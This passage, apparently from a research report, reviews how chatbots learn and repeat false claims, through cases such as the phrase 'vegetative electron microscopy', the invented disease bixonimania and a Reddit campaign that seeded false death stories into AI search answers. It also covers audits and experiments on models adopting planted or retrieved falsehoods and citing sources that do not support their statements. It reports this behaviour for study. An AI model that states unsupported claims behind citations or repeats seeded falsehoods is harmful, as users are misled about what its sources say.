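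None of these studies separates the effect of training text from other reasons models share errors. Gorbett and colleagues say that two models may accept the same false claim because they share a misconception, misread the claim in the same way, or both. Manrique and colleagues mention shared misconceptions but did not search any corpus for them. For the five questions that every model missed, they list likely causes that include ambiguous wording, a contested legal doctrine and a document that nobody had given the models. None of the five errors clearly comes from a false statement in training text.

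*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar designs as possible explanations. Forecasting errors can also correlate simply because sensible forecasters give similar probabilities. If three forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have the same error, even if they have read different things.

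Models may even share an error because information is missing from their training text. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied code in the programming language Rust and found that 55% of invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items. The paper suggests gaps in the training data as a likely reason. If so, the models filled the same gap in the same way, without the false answer appearing in their training text. Ding's models may also have done this when they chose the same tempting wrong option.

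To separate these causes, researchers could train several models on corpora that differ only in whether they contain a particular false statement. If only the models trained on the false statement repeated it, shared text would explain their agreement. The planting experiments show that a model trained on a falsehood will repeat it, so it is reasonable to expect two models to share an error that is common in both corpora. But nobody has measured how many of the errors that commercial models share arise this way.

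### What agreement and disagreement are worth

If a question has one right answer and two models give different ones, at least one model is wrong. That is a good reason to consult a source, but it doesn't show which model to believe. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the more accurate model is right about 75% of the time when the two disagree about a false claim. A user who switches to the second model's answer whenever it differs will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even when models disagree, most of them may be right. The 15 models in the Colombian test were split between right and wrong answers on 205 questions, and the majority was right on about 79% of those.

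An answer is more likely to be right when two models agree on it, but how much more likely depends on the subject and on how the models' errors overlap. Suppose that half of all claims are false and that both models in the example accept every true one. Then 4.8% of the claims that the better model accepts are false. Of the claims that both models accept, 2.4% are false, but the figure would be 0.5% if their errors were independent. Agreement among many models can be stronger evidence. When all 15 models in the Colombian test gave the same answer, it was right at least 95% of the time.

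These averages combine invented answers, which a second model often exposes, with learned errors, which it may repeat. Agreement is the weakest evidence when most of the text on a subject derives from a single original, as with the opening date of a small town's bridge. If one model answers 1931 and a second answers 1913, the user has a reason to look for the town's records. The user still needs those records when both answer 1931, because two models that learned the same misprint would also agree.

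## Chatbots in use: errors traced to their sources, and audits with known false claims

The planting experiments show that false training text can make a model repeat a falsehood. Two other kinds of evidence help show whether this happens in the chatbots people use. Investigators have traced some false answers to the text that probably caused them, and auditors have asked chatbots about known falsehoods and counted how often the chatbots repeated them.

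### A meaningless phrase in scientific papers

Laboratories use scanning electron microscopy to photograph very small structures. "Vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated mistakes.

The first mistake came from scanning two 1950s papers that the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* had printed in columns. The software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The second was probably a mistranslation. Two Iranian papers used the English phrase in 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

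A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in 2022, in a paper that the publisher Springer Nature later retracted. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched for other examples and suggested that they came from the scanning error. He speculated that a language model had picked up the phrase and that fraudulent authors had copied the model's text. This could explain only the later papers, because those from 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3.

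To find out whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase. In a related model, GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained it, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not.

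Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, that the absence of the phrase from older models shows roughly when it entered the training data. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and larger models memorise more. The two could have behaved differently even if they had been trained on the same pages.

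This is still one of the clearest known cases of a learned error. GPT-3 could not search the web, so the phrase came from its training data, and a model that had not learned it would have written "scanning". But the test gave the models a strong cue by starting from the original passages, so it does not show how often a chatbot would mention the technique in reply to an ordinary question.

A user who tried to check the phrase in early 2025 could have found apparent support for it. Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about a 2024 paper that used it, and a spokesperson replied that the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction. Developers could remove the phrase from future training data by deleting every page that contains it, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete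 the articles that expose the mistake.

### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly discolours the eyelids of people who look at screens too much. They published two blog posts about it, then two reports on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review.

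The reports contained obvious signs that they were fake. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), is credited to Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, who do not exist. Its results section calls the 92% accuracy of its diagnostic system impressive because "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and credits its funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. It also wrongly defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The full title of the second report, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), ends with "an r-BS design".

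Several chatbots nevertheless presented the disease as real in April 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* also names the search engine Perplexity.

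Some of these replies answered questions that named bixonimania, and others answered questions about discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström described her own tests to Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. When she mentioned only pink eyelids, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled out other causes and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen.

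Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how text from Common Crawl ends up in a model's answers, but the earliest answers seem to have come from web searches instead. The first report appeared on 26 April 2024, and the blog posts were only slightly older. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, so the chatbots that answered in April are unlikely to have learned about the disease in training. Copilot was built around Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and could have found the posts directly. A model might also treat the disease as real just because the question names it, though this would not easily explain why Gemini mentioned blue light.

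By 2026, developers had had time to train models on the fake reports. Tangermann reports that ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but called it real when asked again a few days later. A firmly learned error should produce more consistent answers. The model may have learned both accounts, its searches may have returned different pages, or OpenAI may have updated the service. Two answers are not enough to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

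The false claim also reached a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Its discussion section described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited one of the fake reports. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed article now supported it. That is plausible, but she did not describe any test comparing models before and after the article appeared.

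### When a journal withdraws a paper

The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on 30 March 2026 after *Nature* contacted it. In the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editor-in-chief attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". Banchhor and colleagues disagreed with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the second fake report on 10 April.

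For sixteen months, then, anyone collecting text for a training corpus could have copied the article without a warning. A retraction changes the journal's page, but not the copies developers have already collected or the models they have already trained. The same problem affects the Springer Nature paper in which the chemist first noticed "vegetative electron microscopy", because the publisher took about two years to retract it.

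A model that has read the retraction notice may still repeat the claim. Slocum and colleagues' models learned plausible falsehoods almost as well from documents labelled as false as from unlabelled ones, and the bixonimania reports carried similar warnings in their own text. A retraction notice is usually on a different page from the copies of the article, which makes the connection between them even harder to learn.

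A retracted paper can also contain true statements. The *Cureus* notice identifies no error in the measurements of the 250 patients. The editor withdrew the article because the references had destroyed confidence in the work as a whole. A chatbot that cites one of these measurements may therefore be correct, but it is presenting a finding as reliable when the journal no longer vouches for it.

### Medical formulas that depended on race

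Some errors come from text that experts once accepted. Doctors use the amount of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation published in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This raised a result of 55 to about 64, above the threshold of 60 that doctors use in diagnosing chronic kidney disease, so the adjustment could delay treatment. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended a new equation that leaves out race.

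Older textbooks and papers still contain the adjustment, often with the justification that Black people have more muscle. *Same child, different risk* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Omiye and colleagues found that four leading commercial models repeated discredited medical claims about race. They asked each model nine questions, five times each, on subjects including kidney function and lung capacity. Every model gave some race-based answers but did not always answer the same question the same way.

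The old equation was official advice until it was withdrawn, so a model that recommends it may be giving an outdated fact. The claims about biological differences that people used to justify such adjustments are better described as learned errors, if the models took them from medical writing. Omiye and colleagues did not trace the answers to particular documents. The answers varied when a question was repeated, as one would expect if the training text contained both the old claims and criticism of them, so asking again might have alerted a user in some cases.

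Those models are now several generations old, so the 2023 results do not show how often current chatbots recommend the old equation. More recent tests have covered other medical errors. *Same child, different risk* examines demographic bias in how models explain childhood obesity, and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues analysed 3.4 million prompts across 20 models. They found that existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language, which is how a false formula in a textbook is worded.

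### TruthfulQA and why it has aged

A traced case shows that a particular error occurred, but not how common such errors are. To measure that, researchers need a fixed set of questions, such as TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Each question invites a false answer that some people believe.

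The researchers wrote the first questions with GPT-3 in mind and discarded most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 in the same style without testing them first. With its most favourable prompt, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, its score is a poor measure of its accuracy on ordinary questions.

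Larger models were generally less truthful, and this result attracted the most attention. In one family, a model with 6 billion parameters gave truthful answers 17 percentage points less often than one with 125 million. Lin and colleagues attributed this to imitation of the training text. But the scoring may also have helped smaller models, because it counted an uninformative reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful.

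Later training weakened this pattern. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored about 60% on a multiple-choice version of the test. GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came from post-training. Developers could therefore reduce these errors in a large model, but not by increasing its size alone.

A high score on TruthfulQA now means less than it did in 2021. The questions and their reference answers have been online for years, so a newer model may have been trained on them. In the original multiple-choice version, the way the options were written could give away the right one, which led Lin's group to replace that version in 2025. The benchmark also concentrates on famous misconceptions, which many web pages correct, so a model could learn all of those corrections and still repeat the bridge's misprinted opening date.

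### Recent audits

Current audits mostly test chatbots as people use them, with web search, on false claims from recent news. The audits' questions and scoring differ too much for their results to form a trend.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims that its staff were investigating. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. NewsGuard has also run its own audits, including one reported in its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* and one of Chinese chatbots reported in Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). In another project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked the same questions every day.

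| Audit | Questions | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | Leading chatbots | Chatbots repeated false information 35% of the time |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Six chatbots | About three-quarters of answers corrected the false story |
| NewsGuard, August 2026 | Ten false pro-China claims | Seven Chinese chatbots | 53% of answers failed to correct the claim |
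| Full Fact, August 2026 | Fake images, misleading videos and false claims; total number not given | ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, among others | 39 major errors in five months |
| Full Fact, later in 2026 | 22 questions on facts and civic topics, asked daily for ten weeks | Several leading chatbots | No model repeated the main falsehood behind the sensitive civic questions |

#### Full Fact's 39 errors

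The August audit lists specific mistakes but does not give the number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from it. Its 39 errors would be a rate of 39% if Full Fact had asked 100 questions, but only about 1% if it had asked 4,000.

Many of the mistakes concerned pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around a power plant in Iran as genuine, and Grok misidentified a fire in Saudi Arabia as one in Tel Aviv. Several models mistook footage of a march in September 2025 for footage of a march in May 2026. Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025, so its original training text cannot have covered the later march. The model must have misjudged the footage or relied on something it found online.

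Grok's denial that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York looks more like a problem with what it learned in training. Mamdani took office in January 2026, and a model trained before then would have learned that somebody else was mayor. Grok may therefore have repeated a fact that had gone out of date, rather than a false claim from its training data.

Full Fact also questioned the chatbots after publishing its fact checks. Grok still identified the power plant picture as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong date for the march. A chatbot can therefore repeat an error after a correction is published, even when it can search the web. These errors persisted, as errors learned in training do, but several concerned events too recent to have been in the models' training data.

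In the later project, Full Fact found a different set of problems. Models presented old figures or policies as current, and sometimes gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. One model failed to give a coherent answer. The 22 questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers, and the models answered many of them reliably. Users are more likely to ask such questions than to ask about newly invented propaganda, though 22 questions cover very little of what people ask.

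#### Foreign propaganda

NPR and NewsGuard chose stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each one they wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots pointed out that the question was based on a false claim.

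NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which gave 180 answers. NPR then judged whether each answer began with a direct and accurate response, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer counted as a debunk only if it did all three. If it did one or two, NPR called it muddled and treated it as a form of failure.

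This standard penalises answers that include the truth but state it too late. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's style. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A careful reader might have become suspicious then, but many people would have stopped reading earlier.

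Chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though NPR's rule for search engines was generous. NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically, so one accurate link was enough to pass, even if a user might have clicked on a false one.

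The short AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and search links. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to correct most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few answers. Microsoft said it encourages users to check sources. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some answers NPR had marked as failures gave useful context and links.

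The average of three-quarters is also less precise than the number of answers suggests, because the 180 answers concern only 15 stories, and a story that misleads one chatbot may well mislead the others. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. If every chatbot gave the same result on each story, it would be about 22 points. The true margin probably lies between the two.

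#### Memory or retrieved pages

All the chatbots in this test could search the web, and the stories were at most about seven months old. Some models had probably finished training before many of the stories appeared. The good result is therefore mainly evidence that chatbots can find and use corrections, and much weaker evidence about falsehoods they learned in training.

Retrieved pages also seem to contribute to the failures. Claude's answers cited state-aligned sources more often when they failed to correct a story than when they succeeded. In a separate audit in several languages, NewsGuard asked chatbots how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president. DeepSeek supported a false figure with an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and Copilot cited a fake news site. In NPR's test, ChatGPT had similar material available but warned that the reported numbers seemed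 to come from Chinese state media.

NewsGuard's 2025 audit found that the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the rate at which they repeated false claims almost doubled to 35%. NewsGuard attributes these changes to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages. NewsGuard did not test the same models with search turned off, so other changes to the models could have contributed.

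Citations do not always show where an answer came from. NPR mentions research from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small share were fabricated. A claim without support on the cited page could come from another retrieved page, from the model's memory, or from a guess.

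Memory may matter more when people ask in a language other than English. NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers suggest that state control of the media has influenced what the models produce in Chinese, and they found a similar pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A favourable answer isn't necessarily false, but a model trained on the same one-sided text could also learn false statements that its English sources would contradict. NPR and NewsGuard asked their own questions only in English.

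Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often on topics where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers on these topics. This agrees with the small-model experiments, in which the balance of true and false text affected what a model learned. Fact-checkers had already noticed all the falsehoods in these audits, which makes these claims easier to correct than an unnoticed misprint.

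### From an audit to everyday use

The percentage in an audit applies only to the questions its designers chose. Someone who wanted the error rate for everyday use would need to know how often people ask each kind of question, and then calculate

overall error rate = sum of (share of questions of each kind × error rate for that kind)

In an invented example, 1% of a person's questions concern false news stories, and a chatbot gets 25% of those and 2% of all other questions wrong. Its overall error rate is about 2.2%, and questions about false stories account for only about a ninth of its mistakes. No audit supplies the real figures.

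A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the kind of question. Models in the tests by UNESCO and University College London answered most climate questions in English correctly, but IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to 33.8% on policy analysis. The same models would have scored much lower in an audit with more policy questions.

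Choosing questions without first looking for falsehoods would remove one source of distortion. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, with 2,100 questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting in six regional services. Their sample represents a day's news better than a list of propaganda stories does, but it leaves out most of what people ask chatbots about, such as health, homework or local history.

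An audit of learned errors would also have to distinguish them from errors that come from web search. Auditors could ask each question several times with search on and several times with it off. If a model consistently gives the same false answer without search, it may have learned the error in training. For some open models, auditors could then look for the false statement in the training corpus.

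## Giving the model sources: experiments on conflicts between memory and documents

Most chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so a model that has learned the wrong opening date for the bridge might correct itself by finding a page that gives 1913. This works only if the system runs a search, the search returns a correct page, and the model follows the page instead of its memory. Experiments show that models usually follow a document that contradicts their memory, but they often do so even when the document is false.

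### Testing memory against a document

In these experiments, researchers first ask a model a question without any document, which shows what it answers from memory. They then ask again with a document that contains a different answer, and record which of the two answers the model gives.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested conflicts between a model's memory and a document, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a passage containing the right answer. The researchers also made copies with wrong answers by multiplying numbers by factors of 0.1 to 10, moving dates by up to a century, and replacing names with similar or absurd ones.

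One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the reference answer was 30 mg. It corrected its answer to 30 mg when given the original passage, and changed it to 45 mg when the passage was altered to give that figure. When the altered passage said 300 mg, the least plausible figure, it went back to 20 mg.

| Model | Memory wrong, document right: kept its own answer | Memory right, document wrong: adopted the document's answer |
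|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 4% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 63% |

When a model's own answer was wrong and the document was correct, the model adopted the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, it gave its own answer or a third one. But Wu and colleagues did not sort the wrong answers by cause, and many were probably guesses. On the news questions, for instance, GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time without a document. A document should correct a guess more easily than a falsehood the model has learned well.

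### Confidence and plausibility

The *ClashEval* results support that expectation. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the probability a model gave its first answer, it followed the document about 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. By that estimate, a model that gives 1931 a probability of 95% would follow a page with a different answer about 5 to 20 percentage points less often than a model that gives 1931 a probability of 50%.

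The researchers also tried using the model's confidence to choose between its two answers, keeping the answer from memory if its confidence ranked higher. With this method, GPT-4o accepted false documents about two-thirds less often, but it also kept wrong answers from memory over correct documents four times as often.

Models followed documents less often when the altered answer was further from the right one. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested plausibility more directly, using questions on which published sources disagree. If a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, for example, a plausible contradicting passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer,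 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible.

This should help with the bridge, because 1913 and 1931 are equally plausible opening dates. It would help less with a learned error that makes the correct answer seem absurd.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works. Each "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already given its own answer in the conversation. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

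| Model | Sentence and question only | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

The percentages show how often each model adopted the false answer. *ClashEval*'s rates for false documents cover only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory. Jeripity Venkata's rates also include questions that the model could not answer, and accuracy without a document in that study was only 40% to 62%. The percentages therefore do not prove that models have become more likely to adopt false answers from documents since 2024.

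Instructing GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge protected it from false text far better than a similar instruction had protected GPT-5.2. Besides testing a different model, Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence and warned that it might be wrong, whereas Sun and colleagues used full passages. But if the model has learned an error, this instruction would be harmful, because the model would be relying on the memory that contains the mistake.

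Jeripity Venkata expected models to be least likely to change their wrong answers, but found no sign of this. When reminded of its earlier answer, Llama 4 adopted the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Most wrong answers therefore seem easy to change. Widely repeated falsehoods may be an exception, because models were least likely to adopt the false sentence on well-known subjects, which probably appear most often in their training data.

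How often a fact changes may also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a conference keynote, reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than the subject's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from a related measure, the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, but that study asked about film directors, and a film's director does not change. If the keynote's result holds for current chatbots, they may resist correction on outdated facts, where a search would otherwise help most.

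The best evidence on how often a newer model answers from a wrong memory despite being given a correct document comes from experiments with planted facts. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Jeripity Venkata measured this.

### Contrary evidence against a planted belief

The models that Slocum and colleagues tested mostly defended planted falsehoods in argument. The researchers also showed these models several paragraphs detailing the truth. Depending on the test, this text was in the system prompt, was presented by a user with varying degrees of authority, or appeared as the result of a web search that the model seemed to have run.

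Every version changed the models' answers substantially. The search result had the strongest effect and the system prompt the weakest. This is encouraging because it suggests that an accurate page can correct even a learned error that persists through a debate.

The researchers then gave an unaltered model a search result containing the false account. For most kinds of fact, it adopted the falsehood about as often as the models with planted falsehoods had adopted the truth. Those models were therefore responding to detailed, authoritative text rather than recognising the true account as true, and would probably have responded to a false account in the same way.

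The simulated search was also better than most real ones, because it returned a full account of the right subject and nothing that contradicted it. A real search may return some pages that support the true account and others that support the false one. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B both accounts and asked which was correct, longer reasoning did little to reduce its preference for the planted false one.

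### When the model answers without searching

A correct web page can't help if the system doesn't search for it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models that could decide whether to search. GPT-5.3 searched for 14% of the prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 58%, Grok 4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. In conversations that 310 ChatGPT users donated, about 6% of exchanges involved a search, although the share was rising.

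The company's instructions to the model explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave the older model o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3, it ran searches for 478 prompts instead of 634. That was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3.

All four models scored higher for factual accuracy on the prompts they answered without searching. GPT-5.3 averaged 3.97 out of 5 on those prompts and 3.50 on the prompts where it searched. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they do not need to search.

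These averages could hide an exception for learned errors. If a model gives 1931 a high probability, there is no more reason for it to look up the bridge than to look up a date it has learned correctly. The scoring might also miss such errors, because the researchers used models from the same companies as judges, and these could mark the same falsehood as correct.

Searching did not always improve the answers either. When the researchers turned search off for the prompts on which the models had used it, the accuracy scores of three models fell, including GPT-5.3's, which dropped from 3.50 to 2.81. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41.

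### When the pages repeat the error

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-generated answer stating that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. According to the answer, he had caught it from Vice President JD Vance, who had also died of it. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that members of a Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI models had been spreading stories about Vance's supposed death. *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (Schurter, 2026) describes the campaign as deliberate sabotage intended to draw attention to problems with AI.

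DuckDuckGo uses several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral rather than building its own. The falsehood most likely reached them through the pages that the search returned, as it did in the earliest answers about bixonimania. Copying was probably not the only cause, however. Dellinger attributes the answer partly to the Reddit campaign and partly to the AI combining sources badly and inventing connections between them.

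Following the page is somewhat reasonable in such a case, because the model's training data cannot show whether a politician has died since training ended. The same tendency to accept new information lets the model correct outdated facts.

The misprinted bridge date is a different problem, because the search engine covers much of the same web that the model learned from. Suppose that 70% of the pages that date the bridge give the misprinted 1931, the rest give the correct 1913, and a search returns five of these pages at random. At least one of the five would give 1913 about 83% of the time, but most of them would give 1931 about 84% of the time. If 95% of the pages had the misprint, the search would return at least one correct page only about 23% of the time.

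A model given several pages may not follow the correct one. In *ClashEval*, adding four related documents to the correct one reduced how often Claude Opus followed the correct document from 90% to 78%, though GPT-4o's rate barely changed. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can outweigh the apparent source, which is also a concern here because the travel guides that copied the misprint would outnumber the town's own records.

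Search engines for chatbots may add to the problem by favouring certain websites. Amani and colleagues found that ten domains supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both lists, but neither appeared in Claude's results. An error common on one of those sites could therefore lead to wrong answers from some chatbots and not others.

### When the citation does not support the answer

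A chatbot can also search, find a correct page and still state the error from memory. If it then adds a link to the page, the answer will look checked. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the inner workings of a model that answers from retrieved text. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

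Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, measured how often models cite sources that do not support their statements. Their tool, SourceCheckup, compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

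Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, ran a much larger test with 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They collected answers from ten models with web search, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and had another model compare 761,495 citations with their sources. About 30.6% of the citations misrepresented the page. In most of these cases, the page did not contain the claim.

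The researchers also judged whether each source suited the subject. A personal blog cited on a medical question, for example, counted as unsuitable. Of all citations, 27.1% failed this test. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 seldom chose unsuitable sources (8.0%) but often misrepresented the sources it cited (42.3%), while Claude Haiku misrepresented fewer (12.3%) but chose unsuitable ones more often (30.1%). Either model could still repeat a learned error. GPT-5 might cite the town's records for a year they do not contain, and Claude Haiku might accurately quote a blog that copied the misprint.

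Google's AI summaries have become more accurate but harder to check. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them on 4,326 searches, and Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. Over the same period, according to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

That figure and the Washington University finding that only about one in nine claims in these summaries lacked support can both be right, because that figure counts whole answers, and an answer fails if any part of it lacks support. If one claim in nine is unsupported, and the failures are independent, an answer containing seven claims has a 56% chance of including at least one unsupported claim.

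A claim that no source supports is more likely to be false, though it may be true. Amani and colleagues split chatbots' answers into single claims and checked each against every page the search returned, whether or not the chatbot cited it. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of those pages and may have come from the model's memory. These claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims in ChatGPT's answers that the adjacent citation supported. An error learned in training could enter an answer from memory even after a successful search.

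### Which learned errors search is likely to correct

Search helps most when the pages are reliable on the questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from memory, then reads one document for each, and 90% of the documents are right. At GPT-4o's rates in *ClashEval*, it would correct about 16 of its 20 errors and lose about 5 of its right answers, leaving 91 correct.

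Now suppose the 20 errors are learned errors that are also common on the web, so only 30% of the documents on those questions are right. The model would correct about 5 errors and still lose about 5 right answers, so searching would not improve its score.

Search is therefore likely to correct a famous misconception, such as the one about cracking knuckles, because many detailed pages explain why it is wrong. It should also correct many outdated facts if it returns recent pages, although models may still give some of the old answers. Both kinds of correction require the system to search, which it is least likely to do when the model is confident.

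Search is much less likely to correct an error that most pages on a subject have copied from one original. A search for the bridge will probably return the same travel guides and encyclopedia from which the model learned the date 1931. The chatbot will then give the wrong year with several links, and a user who opens them will find 1931 on every page.

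## What users do: surveys, recorded behaviour and experiments on checking

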